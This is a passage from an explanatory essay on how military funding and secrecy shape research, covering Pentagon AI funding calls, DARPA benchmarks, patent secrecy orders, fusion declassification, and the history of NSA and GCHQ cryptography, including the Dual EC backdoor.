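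Gross and Sampat found a lasting shift towards the technologies that OSRD had funded, which gives the modest claim some support. But they counted inventions, and a country can produce more electronics patents without its physicists changing what they study.

Stuart Leslie's book on MIT and Stanford, *The Cold War and American Science* (1993), is closer to Forman's view. According to *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017), a blog post about the book, Leslie argued that the military "set the paradigm" for postwar science in many disciplines. The armed forces added large sums for applied and classified research to their existing university contracts. They also set up new laboratories for universities to manage, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for air defence. The military could therefore fund both open and secret research on related subjects at the same university.

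### What the Pentagon asks AI researchers to study

The Pentagon describes much of what it wants from academics in public calls for research proposals. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) collected 7,187 documents from such calls, dating from late 2007 to late 2023. They searched the documents by keyword, used software to find recurring programmes and sort passages by topic, and read a selection closely. They looked for revealing examples and did not try to measure how common each pattern was. They are open critics of military research, which may have influenced the examples they chose.

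The Pentagon defines "basic research" as study that aims at greater knowledge without specific applications in mind. In 2022 basic and applied research together received less than 10% of the Pentagon's research and development budget. Basic research got about a third as much as applied, which put it below 2.5% of the budget. But it matters a great deal to universities. Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre for AI, gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, and its policy allows researchers to publish the results unless the work is in a separate unit or has an exemption.

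Many calls for basic research mention military uses. In 2024 the Pentagon invited "blue sky" proposals for its Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, but required them to relate to long-term national security needs. It also wanted the programme to train students for the defence workforce. The Army invited historically Black colleges to study lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and noted that the technology could help aim artillery.

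Widder and colleagues argue that calling research "basic" makes it easier for academics to take defence money without thinking about what the military will do with their work. They also argue that applicants learn to see problems as the Pentagon does, because this improves their chances of winning a grant. Both ideas are plausible, but funding calls can't show what applicants were thinking. A professor could write a paragraph about artillery to please the Army and then do the study they had already planned.

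Widder and colleagues also describe a pattern they call "one small problem". Officials praise a method, point out something that stops it from working in realistic conditions, and offer money to fix it. In 2011, for example, they complained that game theory described how "emotionless geniuses" behave rather than ordinary people. In 2021 they praised reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for its success at games like chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems.

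DARPA can return to the same problem years later. In 2010 it wanted a camera that could recognise what people were doing, such as leaving a building, and report it in a text message. In 2022 it again asked for machines that could analyse images and video, but this time with a human analyst to help them learn. Widder and colleagues think this may be a tacit admission that the earlier approach had limits.

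Most scientists who apply for a grant, military or civilian, say that earlier work was promising but incomplete, usually correctly. The military differs from other funders in the problems it chooses. A civilian funder might want a game-playing program to help with hospital schedules, while the Pentagon wants it to cope with an enemy's deception.

There is also evidence that ideas move from universities to the Pentagon. Officials tended to ask for a technique soon after it became popular with academics. Control theory was prominent in their funding calls in the late 2000s, network science became more prominent around 2012, and AI was the most prominent by the end of the period studied. Officials were slow to accept deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. In 2017 and 2018, several years after it had transformed image recognition, they wrote of its "crippling fragility",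 and several calls told applicants not to use it. These calls can't have caused the rise of deep learning, although other military programmes funded work on neural networks.

The Pentagon may have had more influence on other subjects. In 2016 officials running its fellowship programme wanted neuroscientists to study how soldiers could cope with too little sleep and too much information, and to develop brain-machine connections that would help people recover from brain injuries. In later years the topic was mostly about AI. Officials wanted brain research to inspire new AI methods, and the connections to link soldiers to AI systems. A neuroscientist who hoped to help injured people would have found it harder to fit this later description.

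These documents are good evidence of what officials wanted and how they described it to academics. They don't show who applied, who won or what the winners did with the money. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that a study of the resulting contracts would add to their work. The documents can't show what neuroscientists would have done without defence money, since many with civilian grants were taking up AI at the same time. Comparing the Pentagon's calls with those of a civilian funder, such as the National Science Foundation, would help show which changes were specifically military. Because the documents come from a public database, they don't cover what the Pentagon asks cleared researchers to do.

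### How DARPA's tests changed language research

Researchers' memories can fill in some of what funding calls leave out. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Gururaja also worked on the study of funding calls, so the two are not fully independent. The older academics remembered a small field, centred on a few American institutions, that depended on what one of them called "patient money". DARPA paid for research without demanding a plan of work or a particular result. Researchers demonstrated a program on a small example, which impressed their colleagues if no machine had done such a thing before.

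The field later came to rely on benchmarks, standard tests that let researchers compare programs. The Penn Treebank, a large collection of sentences with their grammar marked, came out in 1993, and researchers competed for years to improve their scores on it. DARPA also began to make measured progress a condition of its funding. One interviewee gave much of the credit to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted the same measurements every year. Others named two programme managers. One of them, Charles Wayne, was changing DARPA's priorities as early as the mid-1980s.

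There were other causes besides DARPA. Statistical methods, which are natural to judge by a score, were replacing hand-written rules. The field was also growing quickly, from 715 people publishing at its main conferences in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. When everyone knew each other, they could judge work by reputation and conversation, but a larger field needed another way to compare results. The interviews can't show how much each cause mattered, and 26 people's memories of events two or three decades earlier may be unreliable.

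The researchers disagreed sharply about whether the change was good. Some missed the willingness to fund strange ideas that might lead to a breakthrough. Others thought benchmarks had brought people together and forced the field to give up methods that were elegant but didn't work well. Public benchmarks also made research more open in one respect, because anyone with a computer could test a new method against the best existing ones. A military agency helped bring this about by funding unclassified work.

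But tests also disadvantage ideas that take a long time to mature. Some interviewees blamed the emphasis on scores for the neglect of neural networks until about 2011. Neural networks had other problems then, including too little data and computing power, so more patient funders might have paid for another decade of disappointing results. They might also have kept more people working on the method that today's language models use.

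## How much follow-on research is lost when results are kept secret?

Defence money can pay for more research, but secrecy can delay or prevent follow-on research, the later work that builds on a result. Patents offer the best way to measure this loss. The American government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret, and if it later lifts the order, the published patent shows the original filing date. Economists can then work out what was hidden from outsiders and for how long, which they can't do for a report that remains classified.

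### How a secrecy order works

While a secrecy order is in force, an inventor can't publish the invention or get the exclusive right to it that a patent would give. *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (USPTO, 2025) describes the current rules. If the head of an interested government agency concludes that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must issue an order and withhold the patent. The order lasts up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed for as long as it sees a need. Inventors can petition against an order, but the patent office passes their petitions to the relevant defence agency for a decision. The patent office expects to receive only about five requests a year to have an order lifted altogether. An inventor who reveals the invention despite an order risks up to two years in prison.

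New secrecy orders rose from 45 in the 2020 fiscal year to 125 in 2023 and 356 in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's figures. At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 orders were in force. Outsiders can't tell how many of them concern AI because the figures don't show the technologies involved. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) also noted that the government had not released the criteria it was using.

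Most secrecy orders apply to inventions that the government helped to develop, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). A minority, known as "John Doe" orders, bind private inventors, and some academic cryptographers received them in the 1970s. The patent office issued 25 of these in 2023 and none in 2024. A study of all secrecy orders would therefore mix the effects of secrecy with those of government funding, unless it analysed inventors without military contracts separately.

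### The secret patents of the Second World War

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) made that separation for the Second World War. In July 1940, Congress gave the patent office the power to issue secrecy orders. Examiners sent any application that touched on national defence to a special division, where reviewers from the armed forces and three civilian war agencies could read it. If one of them recommended secrecy, the office issued an order, and the inventor could not appeal. One reviewer said he asked whether the invention bore directly on the war effort and whether the information could help the enemy.

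The patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, or one for roughly every 25 applications. Between 2005 and 2015, it issued one for about every 5,000. At the wartime peak, more than 60% of the radar applications that eventually became patents were secret, as was a similar share of those for synthetic resins and rubber. The office lifted nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, mostly on nuclear inventions, which Gross left out of his study.

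Simply comparing secret patents with open ones would make secrecy look good for an invention, because the reviewers had picked out the more important inventions to keep secret. The secret patents eventually received over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same age and field.

Gross therefore compared longer secrecy with shorter secrecy. The orders all ended on one date, so secrecy delayed patents applied for in 1940 by about two and a half years on average and those applied for in 1945 hardly at all. If the reviewers' standards stayed the same, the early and late secret inventions should have been about equally important, and the length of secrecy should explain any difference in follow-on work. Gross found no sign in the reviewers' papers that their standards had changed, although the share of cases in which they ordered secrecy rose from about 25% in 1941 to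 40% in 1945. If they were becoming less selective, the later inventions would have been less important, and Gross would have underestimated the harm from secrecy.

He measured follow-on research by whether later patents cited an invention. Among inventors and companies with no contract from OSRD, the wartime research office, a secret patent filed in 1940 was 6.5 percentage points less likely to receive any citation than a similar patent that reviewers had considered and left open. A secret patent filed in 1945 was 6.4 points more likely to receive one, probably because the invention was more important to begin with. The difference between the two years is 12.9 points, which is nearly 15% of this group's overall citation rate of 86%.

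Gross found no loss of citations for OSRD's contractors, or for all secret patents taken together. Contractors could get permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers, so the ideas could still reach people able to use them. Where Gross did find a loss, it was clearest in whether a patent received its first one or two citations. He could not detect an effect on whether a patent became heavily cited, so secrecy may have done more harm to modest inventions than to outstanding ones.

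Citations were a rough measure in this period. Patent examiners probably added most of them, so a citation shows that two inventions are closely related, but not that one inventor learned from the other. The patent office also did not print citations on patents until 1947. Gross checked his results by tracking new technical words from wartime patent titles in the titles of later patents. Among inventors without OSRD contracts, words from the patents kept secret longest spread less.

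Secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on research for a few years, but not permanently. Patents kept secret for a long time received fewer citations from inventions that came three to four years after them, and the gap faded among later inventions.

### What the companies did next

Some companies left the fields in which they had received secrecy orders. Gross studied companies that had patented in a field before the war and received at least one secrecy order in that field during it. He estimated that a company with half of its wartime applications in a field kept secret was about 12 to 15 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in each five-year period from 1946 to 1960 than a company with almost none kept secret. For companies with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the difference was 20 to 34 points. Gross found no such effect among OSRD's contractors.

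The companies may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because large companies should then have reacted most, but small companies did. A general fall in demand for the companies' inventions when peace came is not a good explanation either, because the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly after the war. Their growth also suggests that other inventors replaced those who left, in which case the country lost less than the affected companies did.

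There is a little evidence that secrecy kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did. By 1949 there was no clear difference. The evidence covers only one company, and its customers may have been able to buy something similar elsewhere.

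The secrecy orders did seem to conceal the technology. Until 1945, new words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in books or in other patents than new words from the titles of open ones. Use of the words from secret patents then jumped as the orders ended. Military censorship was also in force, so the concealment can't be attributed to the secrecy orders alone. Counting words in books also can't show what foreign spies had learned.

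### Secret patents since 1982

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied secrecy orders outside a world war. They found 2,542 patents filed from 1982 to 2000 that had been under an order. They compared secrecy with normal publication, whereas Gross had compared long periods of secrecy with short ones.

Nobody can cite a secret patent until it is published, so researchers looked instead at the earlier patents that each secret invention built on. Suppose a company patents an antenna in 1980. In 1985 another company applies for a patent on an improved version, and the government keeps the application secret for five years. Inventors can still cite the 1980 patent during those years. If seeing the improved version would have encouraged more work on such antennas, the 1980 patent should receive fewer citations than a similar patent whose improved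 version was published normally.

To find similar patents, de Rassenfosse and colleagues matched in two steps. They first matched each secret patent with open ones from the same technical class and application year, choosing only from patents whose examiners had also handled secret applications. They then matched the earlier patents cited by the secret patents with those cited by the open ones. These earlier patents had to have the same class, application year, type of owner (American or foreign) and number of citations up to the year of the secrecy order, so they looked equally promising when the order came.

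| Step | Secret side | Open side |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned secret patents, and the pool of possible matches | 2,121 | 123,618 |
| Patents left after the first matching | 1,941 | 46,291 |
| Earlier patents that these cite | 16,146 | 410,377 |
| Earlier patents left after the second matching | 1,313 | 3,176 |
| Those linked to orders longer than three years, and their matches | 505 | 1,244 |

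The last row gives the main results. While the order was in force, an earlier patent on the secret side received 1.35 fewer citations than its matches, a fall of about 41% from the average of 3.31. A statistical model better suited to small counts gives a fall of 29%. Five years after the secret patent came out, the total shortfall had grown to 2.48 citations, or 45% (33% in the other model), so inventors did not catch up within five years of being able to read the patent.

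These percentages describe follow-on work from the earlier patents, not all research in a field. They also apply only to inventions that someone had already built on, since every earlier patent in the study had at least one citation.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues tested their method on secrecy orders that lasted less than a year. At the time, the patent office published applications only when it granted them, typically after about two years, so these short orders would not have hidden anything for longer than usual. The researchers found no significant effect. They also counted later patents with similar text, which avoids relying on citations, and again found a shortfall.

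The pattern of the fall in citations is good evidence that some research did not happen, though nobody can count inventions for which no one sought a patent. Citations from Pentagon research contractors fell by about 27% relative to their average, and those from everyone else by about 72%. Citations also fell in technical classes where the government had not issued any secrecy orders. Defence companies may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents in fields where they expected secrecy orders, which would reduce citations without reducing research. If this were the whole explanation, however, the fall should come mainly from defence companies, since they know most about secrecy orders.

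Inventors more than 500 kilometres from the owner of the earlier patent cited it significantly less when it had been kept secret, but secrecy had no clear effect on citations by those nearby. Nearby inventors may depend less on published documents because they share knowledge in other ways or work on the same problems anyway.

### When scientists lost access to each other's work

Patents provide little evidence about basic science, but the First World War provides some. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied what happened when scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with those in Germany and its partners. Stamps in Harvard's library show that, before the war, a German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept German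 scientists out of most international conferences for several years. The boycott formally ended in 1926.

After 1914, scientists' citations to recent work from the enemy side fell by about 85% relative to citations to work from their own country. The scientists probably did not know about the newer work, because their citations to the enemy's prewar papers did not fall in the same way. If they had been refusing to cite the enemy out of hostility, they should have stopped citing the older papers too.

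Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on domestic research. American biochemists, for example, had depended on work from the other side more heavily than American biologists had. The estimates imply that the biochemists' output in leading journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the other side also produced less work that was nominated for a Nobel Prize, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

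The war disrupted science in other ways, but the result held when Iaria and colleagues allowed for changes that affected each side or each field differently. It also held when they excluded chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. But these scientists lost conferences and personal contact as well as papers, so the 30% figure does not isolate the effect of withholding papers.

Losing access to the best research did the most damage. Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. If the same is true of secret programmes, the number of results they withhold is a poor measure of the harm, since withholding one important method could do more damage than withholding hundreds of routine reports.

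### What happened when fusion became public

States once kept fusion energy research secret and later released the whole field. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, which releases energy. Project Sherwood, the American programme to control fusion for power, began in secret in the early 1950s, partly because a working reactor would produce neutrons that could be used to make plutonium for bombs. Secrecy made it harder to recruit experienced people and to discuss results at conferences.

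In 1956 Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet bomb project, described Soviet fusion research in a lecture at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. The Soviet Union was at roughly the same stage as the West and had met similar difficulties, so it was now unclear from whom the secrecy was withholding knowledge. According to ITER's *60 years ago*, some Western officials suspected that the lecture was a trick to make naive physicists give away secrets.

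Britain and the United States released information in stages and announced on August 30, 1958 that they had completely declassified their fusion programmes. A newspaper report, *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies*, said that foreign scientists would be able to study at some of the two countries' research centres. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union presented their work at a United Nations conference in Geneva that September. Time's *Monster Conference* (1958) reported that no country could yet say with certainty that it had achieved controlled fusion. The decision to declassify was probably easier because nobody was giving away a working reactor.

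The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took on organising international cooperation in fusion research and founded the journal *Nuclear Fusion* in 1960. The benefits became clear after 1968, when Soviet physicists reported unusually good results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped device that holds hot gas in place with magnetic fields. Western physicists were doubtful, so a British team took its own equipment to Moscow and confirmed the measurements in 1969. Laboratories in other countries soon began to build tokamaks, and Princeton converted one of its machines into one. Under the secrecy of the early 1950s, foreign physicists could not have checked the Soviet results or copied the design so easily.

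Laser fusion, in which powerful beams compress a small capsule of fuel, stayed partly secret for much longer. The National Research Council's *Second Review of the Department of Energy’s Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1990) explained that the capsule and nuclear weapons share the same basic physics. The American government declassified parts of this work only in December 1993. By then researchers abroad were publishing their own results, many of which duplicated earlier American ones, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994). In those cases the research went ahead despite the secrecy, but people spent time and money repeating it.

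Neither history gives a number for the effect of secrecy. Fusion budgets were also changing, and the physics of lasers and tokamaks is too different for a direct comparison.

### How far do these results apply to AI?

The patent studies are a weak guide to the size of the effect in AI. AI researchers mostly share their work through papers, code and trained models, and American law does not allow patents on mathematical ideas as such. Of the 725 secret patents that remained after de Rassenfosse and colleagues' second matching, only 18 were in the main class for computers and data processing. Radar and explosives were much more common. Applying the 40% figure to AI assumes that AI researchers depend on each other's papers as much as radar engineers depended on each other's patents. The dependence may be stronger in AI, because researchers can often try a published method within days.

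AI researchers also tend to rediscover methods quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing the details of its training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a model with similar abilities. If a state hides a method for five years and outsiders find it after six months, they lose six months of follow-on research plus whatever they spent on finding it. But other companies could use o1 and see that the approach worked, so they knew it was worth pursuing. They would not have that evidence from a secret military model, so rediscovery could take longer, especially if the method depends on classified data.

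Classification removes less from open research when a company would have kept some of the results secret anyway. Suppose, as an invented example, that each published result leads to ten follow-on papers and each secret one to six, a loss of 40%. If the state classifies 100 results that universities would have published, open research loses 400 papers. If the 100 results come from a company that would have published only 20 of them, the loss is 80 papers. De Rassenfosse and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to secrecy that companies choose themselves.

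That calculation probably understates the harm of classifying a company's work. Trade secrets leak when staff change jobs, and customers can learn something about a method from the products that use it. Classification prevents much of this, since former employees who talk could go to prison. The wartime evidence also suggests that small companies without a government contract would suffer most. An AI start-up that feared classification might choose another subject, and no count of secret results would include the research it gave up.

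## What happened in cryptography, where secret agencies and open researchers studied the same problems?

Cryptography is the study of how to keep messages private and how to check who sent them. Until the 1970s, most serious researchers in the field worked for intelligence agencies. Then researchers in universities and companies took it up, and the two groups have worked on the same problems ever since. Historians can sometimes compare the date of a secret discovery with the date open researchers made it again, which is hardly possible anywhere else in computing.

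The agencies that matter most here are the American National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ. Both break foreign codes and protect their own governments' messages. Each has conflicting interests in public encryption, which protects banks and companies at home but makes foreign messages harder to read.

### The secret discovery of public-key encryption

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to have to share a secret key beforehand, often by courier. This became unmanageable in large networks, because giving every pair among 1,000 people its own key means distributing 499,500 keys.

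Public-key encryption removes the need to share a secret in advance. Each person has two related keys. They publish one, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keep the other secret, which decrypts it. In RSA, the best-known such system, the keys come from two prime numbers. As a toy example, a recipient picks 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient's private key is 7. Raising 31 to the power of 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

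The number 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. To find the 7 this way, an eavesdropper has to split 33 into its primes. That is easy for 33, but real systems use primes that are hundreds of digits long.

James Ellis of GCHQ had the basic idea of public-key encryption in 1969. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, his inspiration was a secret Bell Labs paper on noise from the 1940s. It described a telephone call in which the listener adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so the speaker needs no secret. Ellis showed in 1970 that written messages could in principle work the same way, but he had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon found a way for two people to agree on a secret key while others listen to everything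 they send (*So who invented public key encryption?*, 2019).

Open researchers knew nothing of this work. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption, along with the same method of agreeing on a key that Williamson had found, now called Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT developed RSA, which is essentially the same system Cocks had found.

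GCHQ kept its work secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. It then began to publish six papers written between 1970 and 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, and Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the same discoveries independently. The claim that GCHQ was first came from GCHQ itself, but in 2016 its director released more of the original documents, two papers Ellis wrote in 1970, as The Aperiodical reported.

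### What the delay cost

Cocks's method stayed secret for 24 years, but open researchers found it themselves after about four. The practical loss in those four years was probably small, because computers were slow and few people outside government needed to send encrypted messages to strangers before the internet. Even GCHQ made little use of the idea at first. In an internal paper of December 1977, Ellis wrote that the agency was now considering possible applications, and that many people worried that an impostor could defeat the system.

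Secrecy also meant that fewer people thought about how the idea could be used. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, points out that the British researchers did not see it as a solution to key management and did not think of digital signatures. To sign a document digitally, a person uses their private key to produce a number that anyone can check with the public key. Businesses need this because they deal with strangers and may end up in court, but an army that issues its own equipment has less use for it. If GCHQ had published in 1973, someone outside might have thought of signatures a few years earlier.

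A British paper in 1973 would probably also have made RSA free for everyone, because nobody can patent a method that someone else published years before. Instead, MIT got an American patent on RSA in 1983, and companies in the United States needed a licence to use it until 2000.

### How the NSA helped design a public standard

In the early 1970s, cryptography research outside the military was haphazard and produced almost no published papers, according to Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. The American government needed a way to protect unclassified data, so its National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST) asked the public for proposals in 1973 and again in 1974. It also asked the NSA to help evaluate them, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*. IBM sent in the only serious candidate, which became the Data Encryption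 Standard, or DES, in 1977.

DES encrypts 64 bits of data at a time by scrambling them in 16 rounds. Each round uses eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Outsiders learned that the NSA had been involved in changing the S-boxes, and suspected that it had planted a weakness that only it could use. They also disliked the 56-bit key, because an earlier IBM cipher had used 128 bits. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day.

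In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, published differential cryptanalysis, a general attack on ciphers of this type. The attacker gets the system to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. If some differences between the encrypted messages appear more often than chance would explain, they reveal something about the key. A cipher's resistance to this attack depends largely on its S-boxes, and those in DES resisted it far better than random ones would have.

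In 1994, Coppersmith revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that he and his colleagues at IBM had designed DES to resist this attack from the beginning. An attacker would need DES to encrypt more than 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen messages, or about a million gigabytes. According to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, the journalist Steven Levy found that IBM had discovered the attack in 1974 and that the NSA had asked the company to keep it secret. Walter Tuchman, who led the IBM team, told Levy that the team numbered the documents and locked them in safes.

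Participants disagree about who designed what. Richard "Dickie" George of the NSA said in 2011 that the agency had changed the S-boxes but added no backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets its maker in (Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011)). Tuchman insisted that IBM had done all the design work. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency worked with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes but also tried to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56.

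If that history is right, the critics were wrong to suspect the S-boxes but right that the key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. For about fifteen years, outsiders could not tell which changes had made DES stronger and which weaker, because explaining them would have revealed the attack.

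The secrecy also left other designers' ciphers vulnerable. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, which Biham and Shamir later broke with the same attack, using only a few thousand chosen messages. NTT's designers could have avoided that weakness if they had known what IBM knew in 1974.

| Discovery | Found in secret | Found openly | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
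| The idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | 6 |
| The method now called RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 |
| Diffie–Hellman key agreement | 1974 | 1976 | 2 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 |

These gaps probably understate how far ahead the agencies were. The table includes a discovery only if open researchers made it again and someone then admitted to the earlier work. Any technique the NSA found in 1974 that nobody else has found since is missing. The years before 1976 are also a poor guide to later ones, because so few open researchers were working then who could rediscover anything.

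DES helped to change that. Academics now had a complete, widely used cipher to attack. The NSA's involvement gave them reason to think it was good, and their suspicion of the agency gave them another reason to examine it. Researchers broke DES with three or four rounds in 1982 and with six rounds some years later, before Biham and Shamir's attack showed why the full version needed all 16. The NSA therefore helped to establish a field of open research, but mainly through a published algorithm. Public-key encryption attracted researchers at the same time, and it is impossible to say how much of the field's growth was due to DES.

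### The fight over publication

The NSA was not used to outsiders publishing on cryptography. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) traces the conflict to 1977, when the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers was preparing a symposium that included several cryptography papers. A member named Joseph Meyer wrote to warn the institute that it and the speakers might be breaking arms export law, which treated some cryptography as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA. The symposium went ahead, although professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally. The government took no action. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

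The government next issued two secrecy orders. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the patent office ordered him to keep it secret, without explaining why or telling him how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle, including Carl Nicolai, received an order covering a cheap voice scrambler they wanted to sell. Both cases caused a public outcry, and the government lifted the orders in June and October 1978. Both orders ended within months, while some of the wartime orders Gross studied lasted for years.

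The NSA also tried to influence research before it began. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science, agreed in 1977 to let the NSA review proposals on cryptography, but said it would ignore objections given without reasons. In 1980 Inman wrote to the foundation about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA thought publishing the likely results would seriously damage national security, and offered to discuss funding the two men itself.

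The foundation funded both anyway. Adleman's grant required him to report any result that might need classification and to delay publishing it for up to sixty days while officials decided. MIT negotiated different terms for Rivest. It argued that Adleman's terms were unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as to other experts.

The NSA had serious reasons to worry about published research. Governments use encryption equipment for decades, so a published attack could endanger machines that no one can quickly replace. A paper could also alert a foreign government to a weakness in its own codes, which the NSA might have been exploiting. But American businesses were starting to depend on electronic communication and needed good encryption to protect themselves from the same foreign governments.

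In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group of nine people, including the NSA's general counsel, to find a compromise. The group considered making researchers submit their papers to the NSA but rejected the idea, partly because its members, none of whom had sought a security clearance, could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It recommended a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the agency would explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or follow the advice. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

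By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, a substantial number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. Evidently, many researchers cooperated. The agency found a national security problem in two of the papers, and Wallerstein reports that the agency and the authors resolved both to everyone's satisfaction.

The result is less reassuring than it looks, because researchers who expected trouble could choose not to submit their papers, and the count leaves out topics that people avoided. The NSA was dissatisfied too, mainly because a paper with a radical breakthrough could still appear without review. The arrangement also gave it little control. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox, but someone leaked the paper to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

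Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the system. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and one agency with the expertise to judge their work. AI today has neither such a small research community nor a single agency with that expertise.

### Dual EC and the loss of trust

DES eventually improved the NSA's reputation, because its S-boxes turned out to be good. A random number generator called Dual EC then badly damaged that reputation. Encryption programs need random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. In 2006 NIST approved four generators, including Dual EC, which came from the NSA.

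Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that mathematicians can add together by a fixed rule. The standard gives two points on the curve, P and Q, without explaining where they came from. The generator keeps a secret number s. It adds Q to itself s times to get the point sQ, and outputs most of the digits of that point's horizontal coordinate. It also calculates the point sP, whose horizontal coordinate becomes the next secret number.

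Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. They see some output and try the 65,536 possible values of the missing digits until they have the point sQ. They then multiply it by d:

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

This gives them the next secret number, and with it all the later output. Anyone else would have to work out d from P and Q, which is far too hard for ordinary computers. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in 2007. They did not accuse the NSA of knowing d, and the standard stayed in force.

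In September 2013 *The New York Times* and other newspapers reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. The documents described a programme to influence commercial products and public standards, and the *Times* connected it to Dual EC. NIST told people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

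Many experts now treat the backdoor in Dual EC as a fact, and so does *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026). The evidence is strong, although nobody has published the number d for the standard's points. Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting Dual EC as soon as researchers found that it could contain a trapdoor.

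Dual EC also exposed users to attackers other than the NSA. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper discovered that intruders had altered its software. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced the point Q in Juniper's version of Dual EC, probably with one for which they knew the matching number.

In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization rejected Simon and Speck, two ciphers that the NSA had designed and published. No one had found a serious weakness in them, but experts from several countries did not trust the designers and wanted fuller explanations than they got. A secret agency can therefore lose some of its ability to contribute openly through distrust, even when its work is sound.

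### Rogaway's argument about what cryptographers owe the public

In a 2015 lecture, Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, asked why his colleagues had changed so little after the Snowden disclosures. In the accompanying essay, "The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work", he argued that cryptography is political whether or not cryptographers intend it to be, because it affects who can know what about whom. He thought academics had turned to elegant mathematical problems and neglected tools that would protect ordinary people from mass surveillance. He wanted more research on such tools, and compared cryptographers' responsibilities with those physicists had recognised after the atomic bomb.

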